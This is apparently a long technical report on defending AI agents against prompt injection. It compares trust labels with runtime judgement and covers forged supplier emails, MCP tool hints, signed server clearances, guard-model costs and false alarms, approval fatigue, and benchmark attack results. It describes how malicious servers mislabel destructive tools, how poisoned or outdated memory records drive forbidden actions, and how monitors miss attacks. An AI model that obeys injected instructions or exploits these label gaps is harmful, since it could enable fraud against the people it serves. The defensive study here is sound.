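A fair argument for judging trust at runtime is that the model reads the current text, so it doesn't depend on a label that may be out of date. It could detect that a trivia tool's description now mentions WhatsApp, or that a wiki page has a strange new step.

A model that judges trust at the moment of action may still rely on old knowledge of the source. What it knows about a website's reputation dates from its training, unless someone supplies newer information. If a fraudster bought a trade magazine's domain last month, the model will probably still associate the name with the magazine. Schuster and colleagues' tests showed that a respectable name can be enough to make models favour a claim.

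A takeover that leaves the writing unchanged is harder still. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that decides from text alone. Let *p*L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

*p*L − *p*A ≤ TV(*P*L, *P*A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently legitimate and forged records read. It runs from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never look alike.

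An intruder in the supplier's mailbox can copy the wording and layout of earlier messages, which brings the distance close to 0. The model will then accept a forged change of bank details about as often as an honest one. A more capable model can't fix this, because the text doesn't show whether the request is forged. Comparing the new account with the one on file doesn't help either, since the two differ in both cases. The company needs evidence from outside the email, such as the phone call.

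The same limit helps explain a pattern in Fei and colleagues' tests. The strongest summarizing models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But they mostly failed to flag an account number written as ordinary data, because legitimate documents contain account numbers too.

Models also can't reliably work out which of two rules is current. In Shen and colleagues' memory tests, telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced forbidden actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%. Without that instruction, the rate ranged from 15% to 60% across nine models, with no link to how capable they were. However, the models never saw the dates or the cancellation marks. A model that saw them might do much better, though software could use the same information to simply remove the cancelled rule.

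### Expiry, hashes, revocation and fresh checks

Four remedies address different kinds of change.

| Remedy | Detects or limits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Any change, after a delay | Changes before the date |
| Content hash | Any edit to the text | A new owner who leaves the text alone |
| Revocation | Problems that somebody has noticed | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| Fresh check before acting | Changes since the last check | Changes between the check and the action |

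None of these recovers a label that a summary has dropped, so the system has to treat unlabelled text as untrusted. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabelled tool output as trusted by default.

An expiry date is the only one of the four that works without anybody noticing a problem or rechecking the source. Governments similarly set dates for declassifying secrets. A shorter period leaves fewer stale labels but interrupts more legitimate work, so a company might give a payment source a month and a reference site a year.

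A content hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. It suits text that should stay the same between reviews. Practical DevSecOps recommends recording a hash for every MCP tool server and asking for approval again if the hash changes. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents a scanner aimed at the same attack, in which a server is changed after it has been approved.

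On the open web, checking images against hashes would raise far too many alarms. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed within about five months. They examined a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing that appeared malicious. Hashes also do nothing unless software checks them. Two older datasets came with hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images didn't check them.

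Revocation works quickly once somebody notices a problem, provided the software enforces it when the agent retrieves the text. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a filter that withheld cancelled rules reduced forbidden actions from 43.1% to zero. One of the five memory systems doesn't tell applications which records it has cancelled, so the researchers built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. On that system, the guard only reduced forbidden actions from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

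An early version of their guard guessed a record's age from its position in the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the cancelled one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The final version withholds a record only when it has evidence that the record is older. Revocation must also cover anything the agent has derived from a cancelled record, including its own notes, and software can find this derived material only if it has kept a record of where it came from.

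For payments, a fresh check is worth the trouble. Just before paying the supplier, software can check whether anyone has changed the account on file since the last payment. If so, the clerk calls the supplier to confirm the change, then approves payment of only that amount to that account. The call works even if an intruder has edited the supplier record, as long as the intruder couldn't also change the phone number, so the company should store the number where people who can edit bank details can't access it.

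## Forged and mistaken labels

A label can also be wrong from the start, because somebody forged it or the person who wrote the labelling rule made a mistake. How likely this is depends largely on who writes the label and who can change it later. Suppose a wiki page has an "Approved by Finance" banner. If the banner is part of the page's editable text, anyone who can edit the page can add one. If the wiki software shows it only on pages from a list that the finance team controls, a forger needs a finance employee's account or access to the wiki's server.

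### What a forger would need

The table runs from the sources of a label that are easiest to fake to those that are hardest.

| Source of the label | Example | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text inside the document | A line stating that finance has approved a payment | The ability to write the document |
| Fields the sender fills in | The name beside an email address, a file's "author" property | A program that lets the sender fill them in |
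| Fields a tool's server fills in | A flag marking a tool as read-only | Control of the server |
| Facts the receiving system observes | The account that edited a wiki page | Somebody's account, or access to the receiving system |
| A cryptographic signature | A signed statement of which data a server may handle | The private key, or its owner's cooperation |

Text inside a document is worthless as a trust label because the document's author controls it. Microsoft's example of a malicious bug report includes such a label, a fake system message. Fields that the sender fills in are barely better, but people mistake them for evidence more easily because software often stores them next to facts it has checked. For example, an index that copies the "author" property of an uploaded file is storing the uploader's own claim.

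Facts that the receiving system records itself are much better evidence than claims in the text. A wiki's software can record which account made each edit, whatever name appears in the text. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to its tool server that restricts text written by untrusted contributors in public projects. GitHub can presumably identify these contributors from its own records of access rights.

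The order is only a rough guide, because an attacker doesn't always have to forge anything. Someone who steals a supplier's password can send mail from the real account, and the supplier's server will sign it. Labels also need protection after software has written them. If every program that uses an index can change the "trusted" field in it, an attacker who controls any one of those programs can forge the label.

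### What email checks establish

Three standards help a company's mail server work out whether a message really came from the domain in the sender's address, which is the part after the @ sign:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework). The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the delivering server is on the list for the domain in the message's return address, which readers rarely see.
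- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). The receiving server checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, which readers do see.

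DMARC is necessary because a fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of their own and still put the supplier's address in the "From" line. Suped's *rfc 9989 explained the dmarc changes security leaders should know* gives the condition for passing, which in symbols is

DMARC = (SPF ∧ *d*SPF ≈ *d*From) ∨ (DKIM ∧ *d*DKIM ≈ *d*From),

where each *d* is a domain and ≈ means that two domains match. The domain's owner can require an exact match or accept any domain that belongs to the same organisation.

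*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr, 2026) sets out the current version of the standard, which replaced the earlier one in May 2026. A domain's owner can ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails the DMARC check, but each receiver decides what to do with it.

The next table applies these checks to messages that appear to come from the supplier.

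| Who sent the message | DMARC result |
|---|---|
| A stranger who puts the supplier's exact domain in the "From" line | Fails |
| A stranger who owns a domain that looks like the supplier's | Can pass, for the lookalike domain |
| A stranger with a free mail account and the supplier's name beside the address | Can pass, for the mail service's domain |
| An intruder in the supplier's mailbox | Passes, for the supplier's domain |
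| A dishonest employee of the supplier | Passes, for the supplier's domain |
| The supplier, through a mailing list that alters the message | May fail |

A company can catch a lookalike domain if its label records which domain passed verification, not just the word "verified". Software can then compare that domain with the one in the supplier's record.

A message from an intruder who has logged in to the supplier's email account passes all three checks. SPF checks the delivering server, and the intruder is using the supplier's own. DKIM checks a signature that this server adds to mail from anyone who has logged in. DMARC compares the domains, which match. The checks correctly show that the supplier's domain sent the message, but they don't show who was logged in, so the company still needs to phone the supplier before it changes the account number.

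The results of these checks can also be forged. The receiving server usually writes them into a message header, but a sender can add a similar header in advance. The company's server therefore has to remove any such header it did not write, and the labelling software should read only the server's own.

### Four hints about tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach labels called annotations to its tools, as a March 2026 post on the MCP blog explains. Apart from a display title, the annotations are four true-or-false hints, which have been part of the standard since March 2025.

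| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| idempotentHint | An agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

The hints describe tools, not the text that tools return. Of the hints, openWorldHint is the closest to a trust label, because a tool that reaches outside parties may return text from a stranger. But "outside" may mean either beyond the user's computer or beyond the company's network.

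Applications that run agents must treat all annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, the operator of a malicious server could mark a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only, so that the application runs it without the usual request for confirmation.

The protocol's designers disagreed about how useful such a hint is. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how an application could use a flag it knew was untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's title. They settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each application decide how much weight to give them.

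Hosmer's position seems right for an application that follows the defaults. The defaults already assume the worst on all four points, so a hint can only make the application less careful, which is what an attacker would want. The post replies that hints needn't be perfectly reliable if a policy check compares them with other evidence. That is reasonable, but the security then comes from the other evidence. For hard guarantees, the post itself recommends network controls or running the tool in a closed environment.

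Few applications draw the distinction that all this depends on. According to the post, most trust a server simply because the user chose to install it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, lists implicit trust among the protocol's risks.

### The proposal to label results

A single label on a search tool can't distinguish a colleague's note from a stranger's comment in the same results. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have therefore proposed labeling the data that tools return. Their Specification Enhancement Proposal, SEP-1913, grew out of problems they had running MCP in production.

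Morrow summarised it in November 2025, in a note linked from the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. A server could mark data as sensitive, private or from the open world, give its source, and flag suspected malicious activity. It could label each item in a mixed result separately. Applications would carry the sensitivity marks through the agent's session and add trust information to later requests.

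SEP-1913 was still a draft on 20 April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The charter also leaves open whether results should have annotations. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* describes the July 2026 revision as the largest since the protocol's launch but does not list trust labels among the main changes.

Under SEP-1913, the server would still write the labels, so a dishonest operator could mark poisoned text as harmless. The proposal would help most with honest servers that handle other people's text, such as mail and code-sharing services. Even a warning from an untrusted server would be useful, because an application loses little by treating the flagged output as dangerous, while relying on a false label of safety could cause serious harm.

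### A signed clearance

A signature can prevent a server from inventing its own credentials. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a scheme of this kind, first released in May 2026, which Metere's company Enclawed uses in its agent software. It works as follows:

1. The server publishes a short document with its identity, its publisher and a clearance level, such as "internal" or "restricted". An approved signer has signed all of these together.
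2. The agent's software looks up the signer in its own list of keys. It checks that the key has not expired and that this signer may vouch for this level.
3. The software checks the signature, which would no longer be valid if anybody had raised the level after signing.
4. It compares the server's level *s* with the level *r* that the task requires, and continues only if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).
5. If the document lists particular web hosts, the software checks that the server is on one of them.
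6. Before each tool call, it checks that the company has approved that tool on that server.

In Enclawed's stricter version, a failed check blocks the connection. The open version gives a warning and lets the application decide.

Metere had a language model generate 14,378 different forged documents, and the software rejected them all. This is weak evidence, because the model could not have produced a valid signature without an approved key. Another set of tests was more useful. It showed that an earlier version did not tie a document to particular hosts, so an attacker could have copied a genuine document to a different server. The list of hosts fixes this, but it is optional, and a document without one relies on other protections.

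A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text. Whether the text is true depends on how careful and honest the signer was. The expense claim that Zhu and colleagues describe, for example, has two valid signatures but no real approval.

The statement may also be true but irrelevant. Suppose a signer correctly certifies that a mail server may handle confidential data, and the server then delivers the fraudulent email about the supplier's new account. The certification covers which data the company may send to the server, so it doesn't support any claim in the mail the server delivers. Metere explicitly excludes the content that passes through an approved server, misbehaviour by its approved tools, and changes after approval. The scheme also cannot yet revoke a stolen key before it expires.

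The case that prompted the scheme involved Google's Gmail server, which Enclawed wanted its agent to use. Google publishes no such document for the server, so Enclawed signed its own file, which names the server and lists the tools the agent may use there. The signature is good evidence that Enclawed approved the connection, but Google has not vouched for the file or the connection.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and proposes signing every MCP message and tool definition. The signatures could reveal that an outsider had altered a tool's description, but the tool's owner could still sign a malicious new one.

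### Honest mistakes

Labels can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest, because somebody has to decide in advance who could have written each kind of data. GitHub has done this for the results of its own MCP server, without waiting for SEP-1913. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for code written in the Go language, gives the reasons for each label:

- Bug reports are always untrusted, since an attacker may have written them.
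- Files in public projects are untrusted because anybody can propose changes to them.
- Files in private projects are trusted because only approved collaborators can change them.
- Logs from automated runs are untrusted because they can repeat text from outside contributors.
- Security alerts are untrusted, although GitHub produces them, because they quote the suspicious code.

The rule for private projects can still go wrong. If a collaborator copies a passage from a forum into a file, the passage gets a trusted label. The collaborator may also be an agent that has just read a web page. GitHub's label correctly shows who saved the file, but the policy check would treat it as evidence of who wrote the text.

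Developers can also disagree about whether the same content should be trusted. In Microsoft's walk-through with the malicious bug report, the tool that reads project files labels them as trusted, although the project is public. Under GitHub's rules, those files would be untrusted.

One label may also have to cover calls that need different labels. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which labels whole tools and enforces the labels at a gateway between the agent and its servers. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality level for what it reads and another for what it writes. But GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private projects, so neither level is right for every call. Ntousakis suggests having the tool return a label with each file, or splitting it into separate tools for public and private files. Developers or administrators write the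 labels by hand, and Ntousakis accepts that they may do so inconsistently.

A GitHub search may cover several projects, but GitHub gives the whole result one label, which is "private" if any of the projects is private. GitHub reasons that an agent can copy the items anywhere once they are together in its context. If a developer reversed this rule by mistake, so that one public project made the whole result public, the software would let private code out even if nobody had attacked the label. Labeling each item separately is useful if the software can also keep the items apart, as Microsoft's framework can when it hides untrusted ones from the main model.

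Fan and colleagues examined four kinds of error in PACT, some much more harmful than others. If a developer leaves out an argument's requirements or a check it should have to pass, PACT blocks the call. Its backup policies catch some arguments with the wrong role. If a tool's output has too high a trust level, nothing catches the error, because every later check relies on that level.

### When nobody has written a label

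Developers will forget some labels. If they forget one tool in 20, independently, the chance that an agent with 20 tools has at least one unlabelled tool is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

When a tool has no label, the system uses a default. If that default is trusted, the tool's output can influence payments and file changes, probably without anyone noticing. An untrusted default blocks legitimate work, so somebody is likely to complain and add the missing label.

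Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES initially treated unlabelled tool output as trusted by default, though the May 2026 announcement invited comments on a stricter default. Microsoft's documentation now describes this output as untrusted by default, so the company has probably made the change.

| System | What it assumes without a label |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, announcement | Tool output is trusted and public |
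| Microsoft, documentation | Tool output is untrusted and public |
| PACT | Web pages, emails and retrieved files have the lowest trust level |
| MCP hints | The tool may destroy data and reach outside parties, and is unsafe to repeat |

According to the documentation, unlabelled tool output still counts as public, so if a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality policy won't stop the agent from posting salaries on a website. An individual piece of content without a label, as opposed to a tool's output, still counts as trusted.

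The documentation also states that a tool without a label takes the combined label of its inputs, but does not explain how this fits with the untrusted default. Under the input rule, if a tool fetched a stranger's web page from an address the user typed, the page would inherit the user's trusted label instead of being treated as untrusted. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by labelling every tool that brings in outside data.

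MCP's defaults are cautious, but the protocol can't make applications follow them. The blog post reports that many servers have no annotations and that applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

### Text that the user pastes in

Suppose the clerk copies the supplier's email into the chat and writes, "Please pay this." The application receives all of this as one message from the clerk, and PACT labels anything the user types as USER. To find a value's source, PACT checks for an exact match in the user's input before it checks tool results. The thief's account number is in the clerk's message, so PACT would normally accept it in a payment, although it would block the same number if the assistant had fetched the email itself.

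FIDES has the same difficulty because it assumes that the user is trustworthy. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode also has this difficulty, since it receives the user's messages, including whatever the user has pasted into them.

The clerk may have endorsed the invoice as a whole by pasting the email, but may not have noticed that the account number is new.

Software could reduce the problem by recording which parts of a message the user pasted, which the application can observe. But people also paste their own text, such as a draft from another program. Software could instead search the mailbox for each value in the message and use the lower trust level if it finds a match. This would catch the thief's account number, but it would also give the lower level to an address that the clerk typed from memory if the address appears in the signature of an old email.

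### Which errors a model could catch

A model's judgement helps most with pasted text. The supplier's email probably opens with a greeting to the accounts department and ends with the supplier's signature, so a model can recognise that the clerk did not write it. OpenAI expects its models to make this distinction when a user pastes an article with a suspicious postscript.

A model could also question a label that plainly gives content too much trust. If a tool's output is labeled trusted but contains a message addressed to AI assistants, or reads like a public comment thread, the developer probably mislabeled it. A model might also notice that a tool named "delete_file" has a read-only hint. But an attacker who runs the server can avoid that mismatch by giving the tool a harmless-sounding name.

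Ordinary software is better than a model at spotting a lookalike domain, because it can compare the domain character by character with the one on record for the supplier. Neither can tell from a well-written email that an intruder is using the supplier's mailbox. A false statement with a valid signature is just as hard to detect unless the system has other evidence about the facts.

A company can let the model lower trust but never raise it, as RTBAS does with its screening model, by using whichever is lower:

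effective trust = min(trust from the label, trust from the model).

The drawback is that the model can't correct a label that is too strict, such as an untrusted label on the company's own supplier records, so a person has to. The model could lower the label on the account number in the pasted email from USER to EXTERNAL. The policy check would then hold the payment until the clerk had phoned the supplier.

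## What labelling and judging cost

Most of the work of labelling happens before an agent acts. Somebody has to decide how far to trust each source, software has to label the text, and both have to repeat the work when things change. Judging takes money and time at every action. Both approaches also block some legitimate work, and the time people spend sorting that out can easily cost more than the labels or the model that does the judging.

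### An index of a million chunks

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company stores a million chunks of text from 200 sources, such as wiki sections, mailboxes and supplier websites, and its agents retrieve 2% of the chunks in a year. An employee's time costs $60 an hour. Choosing a label for a source takes 15 minutes, and renewing the label takes 5 minutes, three times during the year.

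*MENTOR* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, at $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written. At those prices, labelling a chunk costs about $0.0002 if the model reads 500 tokens and writes 10. Judging an action costs about $0.0014 if it reads 3,000 tokens and writes 100.

| Method | Work in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An employee labels each source | 200 sources × 30 minutes | $6,000 |
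| A model labels every chunk, four times | 4 million labels | $864 |
| An employee labels every chunk, once | 1 million × 1 minute | $1,000,000 |
| An employee labels each chunk when an agent first retrieves it | 20,000 × 1 minute | $20,000 |
| A model judges 1,000 actions a day | 365,000 judgements | $496 |
| A model judges 10,000 actions a day | 3.65 million judgements | $4,964 |

With these numbers, judging on use is cheapest below about 1,700 actions a day. Above that, having a model label every chunk is cheaper. Labelling by source becomes the cheapest of the three when there are more than about 12,000 actions a day and 7 million chunks, because its cost doesn't grow with either. If an employee does the labelling, labelling by source is always cheaper than labelling by chunk, since each source here supplies 5,000 chunks.

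An employee who labels every chunk in advance wastes 98% of the effort, because no agent ever retrieves most of the text. Labelling each chunk only when an agent first retrieves it avoids this waste. The company can still record each chunk's origin at ingestion, which takes almost no effort because software copies it automatically.

A model labels a chunk from its wording, while the $6,000 pays for decisions about who can write to each source.

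### The price and delay of a guard model

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that has a model judge the critical operations a coding agent tries to run. The guard made an average of 7.8 judgements per task, which together cost $0.0036. The agent was also cheap to run, so the guard added 38% to the cost per task. It also raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds. An earlier guard, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and more than quadrupled both cost and time.

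Delay depends on how much the guard writes. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.5 that took 3.75 seconds per step. A guard that gave its reasons added 1.57 seconds, and one that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" added 0.15 seconds. Over 10,000 actions, the first guard would add about 4.4 hours of waiting across all users, and the second would add 25 minutes.

Fixed rules usually add almost no delay. In one of *MENTOR*'s tests, an agent took 0.59 seconds per proposed tool call without a defence and 0.57 with AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules. It took 3.01 seconds with a guard model and 30.7 with Progent, which has a model write its rules, so a rule-based design can be slower than a guard model. CaMeL's planning nearly triples the number of tokens.

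### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 5 of them caused by attacks, and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. Even if it catches every attack, the share of its alarms that are real is only

5 / (5 + 0.01 × 9,995) ≈ 4.8%.

That is about 100 false alarms a day and at most 5 real ones. If an employee spends two minutes on each false alarm, the company pays about $73,000 a year for that time, nearly 15 times what it pays for the model.

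The 0.4% false-alarm rate of Claude Code's auto mode would produce about 40 false alarms a day, and the 8.5% rate of its first stage alone would produce about 850. Anthropic limits the second stage's computation by reusing nearly all of the first stage's processed input. After a false alarm, the agent usually retries once, without taking up anyone's time.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05%. Few tests are large enough to show a rate that low. *AgentRedBench* (2026) presents a small detector for tool results that raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless ones. That result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 2.7%, or 270 false alarms in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a company would need to see about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

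### AgentDyn and the tasks that rules block

The corresponding drawback of label rules is that they block legitimate work, as with FIDES on AgentDojo's banking tasks. But fixed rules have the most trouble when an agent must change its plan in response to what it finds, and only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

They built AgentDyn to test this. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, paired with attacks to make 560 cases. The average task takes about seven steps and uses three applications. Every task contains a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. For instance, when the agent tries to pay for a shopping order, the shop may tell it to verify the account with a one-time code sent by email.

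The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2, a detector | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed only an eighth as many tasks as it did without a defence. Tool Filter selects the agent's tools at the start, based on the user's request, so it may remove the mail tool before the agent learns that it needs an emailed code. Progent updates its rules during the task, but it had trouble setting the right permissions when there were dozens of tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks. DRIFT plans first and has a model decide whether to allow departures from the plan, which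 let the agent complete more tasks.

These results are better evidence about fixed plans and tool permissions than about trust labels, because only CaMeL tracks where data came from. PIGuard blocked about as much as the rules did, so over-blocking is not limited to rules. CaMeL's zero is also uncertain. When SARA's designers ran CaMeL on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 25.3% of the tasks, whereas Li and colleagues recorded zero with the same model. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each set of tasks.

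With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules look like an even worse trade. The undefended agent completed 71.7% of tasks, and only 0.9% of attacks succeeded. Progent cut that to 0.2%, but the agent then completed just 16.7% of tasks. The protection would be more useful against stronger attackers, however. The attacks in this test followed a well-known template that newer models have probably seen in training. When the benchmark's designers tailored attacks to each scenario, 3.0% succeeded against the undefended agent.

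Agents can complete many more tasks under rules if they learn why a call was blocked. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, traced each value in a tool call to the records it came from. When a call broke a rule, their software told the agent which condition had failed and where it could find an acceptable value. On AgentDyn, an agent running on Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks, 6.5 percentage points more than without the defence, and no attacks succeeded. Completion was 36.2 points below the undefended rate when the software instead ended the task at the first violation, and 10.5 points below it when the software sent only a generic message that the agent had violated a security policy.

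In *APPA*'s tests on simulated company tasks, blocking without suggesting a remedy cut task completion to 35.0%. The system's designers attribute its usefulness to recovery as well as blocking.

Someone still has to write the rules. Summers and colleagues corrected the policies for ten tasks by hand and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the rest from a sample of these. Each policy was specific to its task, and a company can't write such policies in advance for requests it hasn't seen. Some policies also asked a language model whether a text contained instructions to the agent, so the zero can't be attributed to provenance rules alone.

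Rules that fit the work closely can eliminate over-blocking. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared rules derived by hand from a written policy with a model that checked each data-changing call. The rules blocked no harmless calls and needed no model calls. The model wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless calls, or 8.2% when it worked from a checklist. However, the rules stopped only three calls in total, so the test was not demanding.

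### How many tools have labels

For tools that connect through MCP, server operators could do some of the labelling by filling in the four standard hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in July 2026 and found that 74.0% had at least one hint. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had filled in every hint on all of them. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint was 52.8%. Only 12.9% of all the tools had a usable hint about whether they were destructive, because that hint means nothing on a tool marked as read-only.

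Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that run on a user's own computer. Fewer than half started. Of the 194 that started and offered tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Of the tools, 58.8% had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of better-known servers, so a survey of popular servers would understate how often hints are missing.

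The work is modest for any one developer. The median server in Afsar's sample has eight tools, which means 32 true-or-false answers. The largest has 300 tools and would need 1,200. Renewal can also take little work if software watches for changes. Afsar cites a study by Bharti of 19,099 servers over about three months, in which only 8.6% of the descriptions changed. A company could recheck the servers whose descriptions change and leave the others until their labels expire, though this could miss a change of owner that leaves the description untouched.

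When hints are missing, people face more approval prompts. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings let the agent use the tool without any enforced approval. If every application asked first unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, that share would drop to 5.4%, and the remaining pairs would all involve tools whose hints are wrong. But people would also face prompts in 82.6% of the pairs involving harmless tools that a simple screening program had flagged as risky, up from 32.5%.

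### People who click "approve"

Both approaches send their hard cases to a person, who has to endorse data that a label rule can't accept or decide on actions that a runtime reviewer can't settle. Narisetty and colleagues point out that asking a person is the usual solution for tasks that have to act on outside text, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, and that it leads directly to approval fatigue.

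Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the experiment with planted commands, which is better evidence, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

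In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but the habit also appears in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

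For runtime judgement, this makes false alarms dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose the reviewer passes all 105 of its daily alarms to an employee who, like the tired testers, refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. Over four days, the employee would stop one attack and let 19 through. It is safer to return a blocked action to the agent first, as auto mode does. Auto mode also has a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead with one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than a click.

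Label rules have a different problem. They stop the same legitimate task every time. A clerk who has to endorse the amount on every invoice will soon do it without looking, and choosing "Always Allow" would remove the protection. The company should change such a rule, for instance by taking the amount from the purchase order. Running commands in a closed environment also helps, since many actions then need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that this cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

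A label lets the prompt give a specific reason, such as that the account number came from an outside email and differs from the one on file. Some evidence suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to read. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

The company can require a phone call instead of a click to approve a change of bank details. If it has 300 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year, that means 15 ten-minute calls, or two and a half hours a year.

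## Lessons from government security classification

Governments were labelling text, and carrying the labels over to anything derived from it, long before AI agents existed. The United States has done this under a series of presidential orders since 1940, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Decades of audits give some idea of how good the labels are and what the system costs.

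The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still sets the rules for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, confirmed this in August in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

### How American officials label secrets

Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

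Only designated officials may make an original classification, which is the initial decision that information needs protection. Agencies reported having 1,661 such officials, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Their decisions go into classification guides, which list the facts to protect, the level for each and how long the classification lasts. Anyone with a security clearance who later repeats or summarises the information must copy the marking to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it produces nearly all the labels. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* lists 58,501 original decisions that year and about 49 million derivative ones.

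Suppose a navy official decides that the range of a new radar is Secret until 2036. An analyst writes a report with one paragraph on the radar's price, which is public, and one on its range. The analyst marks the price paragraph (U), for unclassified, and the range paragraph (S). The whole report is then Secret, because the overall marking follows the most sensitive paragraph. If the report also uses a source that stays Secret until 2040, it takes the later date:

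level(report) = max(levels of its paragraphs)

date(report) = max(dates of its sources).

FIDES follows the same principle when it gives combined data the more restrictive label. Marking each paragraph separately limits how far the label spreads, since a colleague who copies only the price paragraph gets unclassified text. Labelling each field of an email separately limits the spread in the same way for an agent.

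DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* teaches Pentagon staff that unclassified items can become classified when somebody puts them together, a case that this arithmetic does not cover. Similarly, one overdue invoice reveals little about a company, but a list of every overdue invoice may show that the company is running out of cash. A propagation rule that computes a label from its inputs would give the list the same label as each invoice, so somebody has to look at the list as a whole.

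A clearance at the right level does not by itself entitle anyone to read a document. The person holding the document must also decide that the reader needs it for their work. The government combines a label written in advance with a judgement made at the moment of access, much as the hybrid designs for agents do.

Labels also have an end date. In fiscal 2017, officials set it at ten years or less for 66% of original classification decisions. Records with lasting historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an agency has an exemption, and agencies review exempted records again by the time they are 50 years old. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, welcomed the order's principle that "No information may remain classified indefinitely".

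### What auditors find when they check the markings

GAO examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices that work for the Secretary of Defense. It found 213 marking errors, and 93 of the documents (84%) had at least one. GAO could not draw a random sample, because nobody knows how many classified documents the Pentagon holds, so the figures describe only those five offices.

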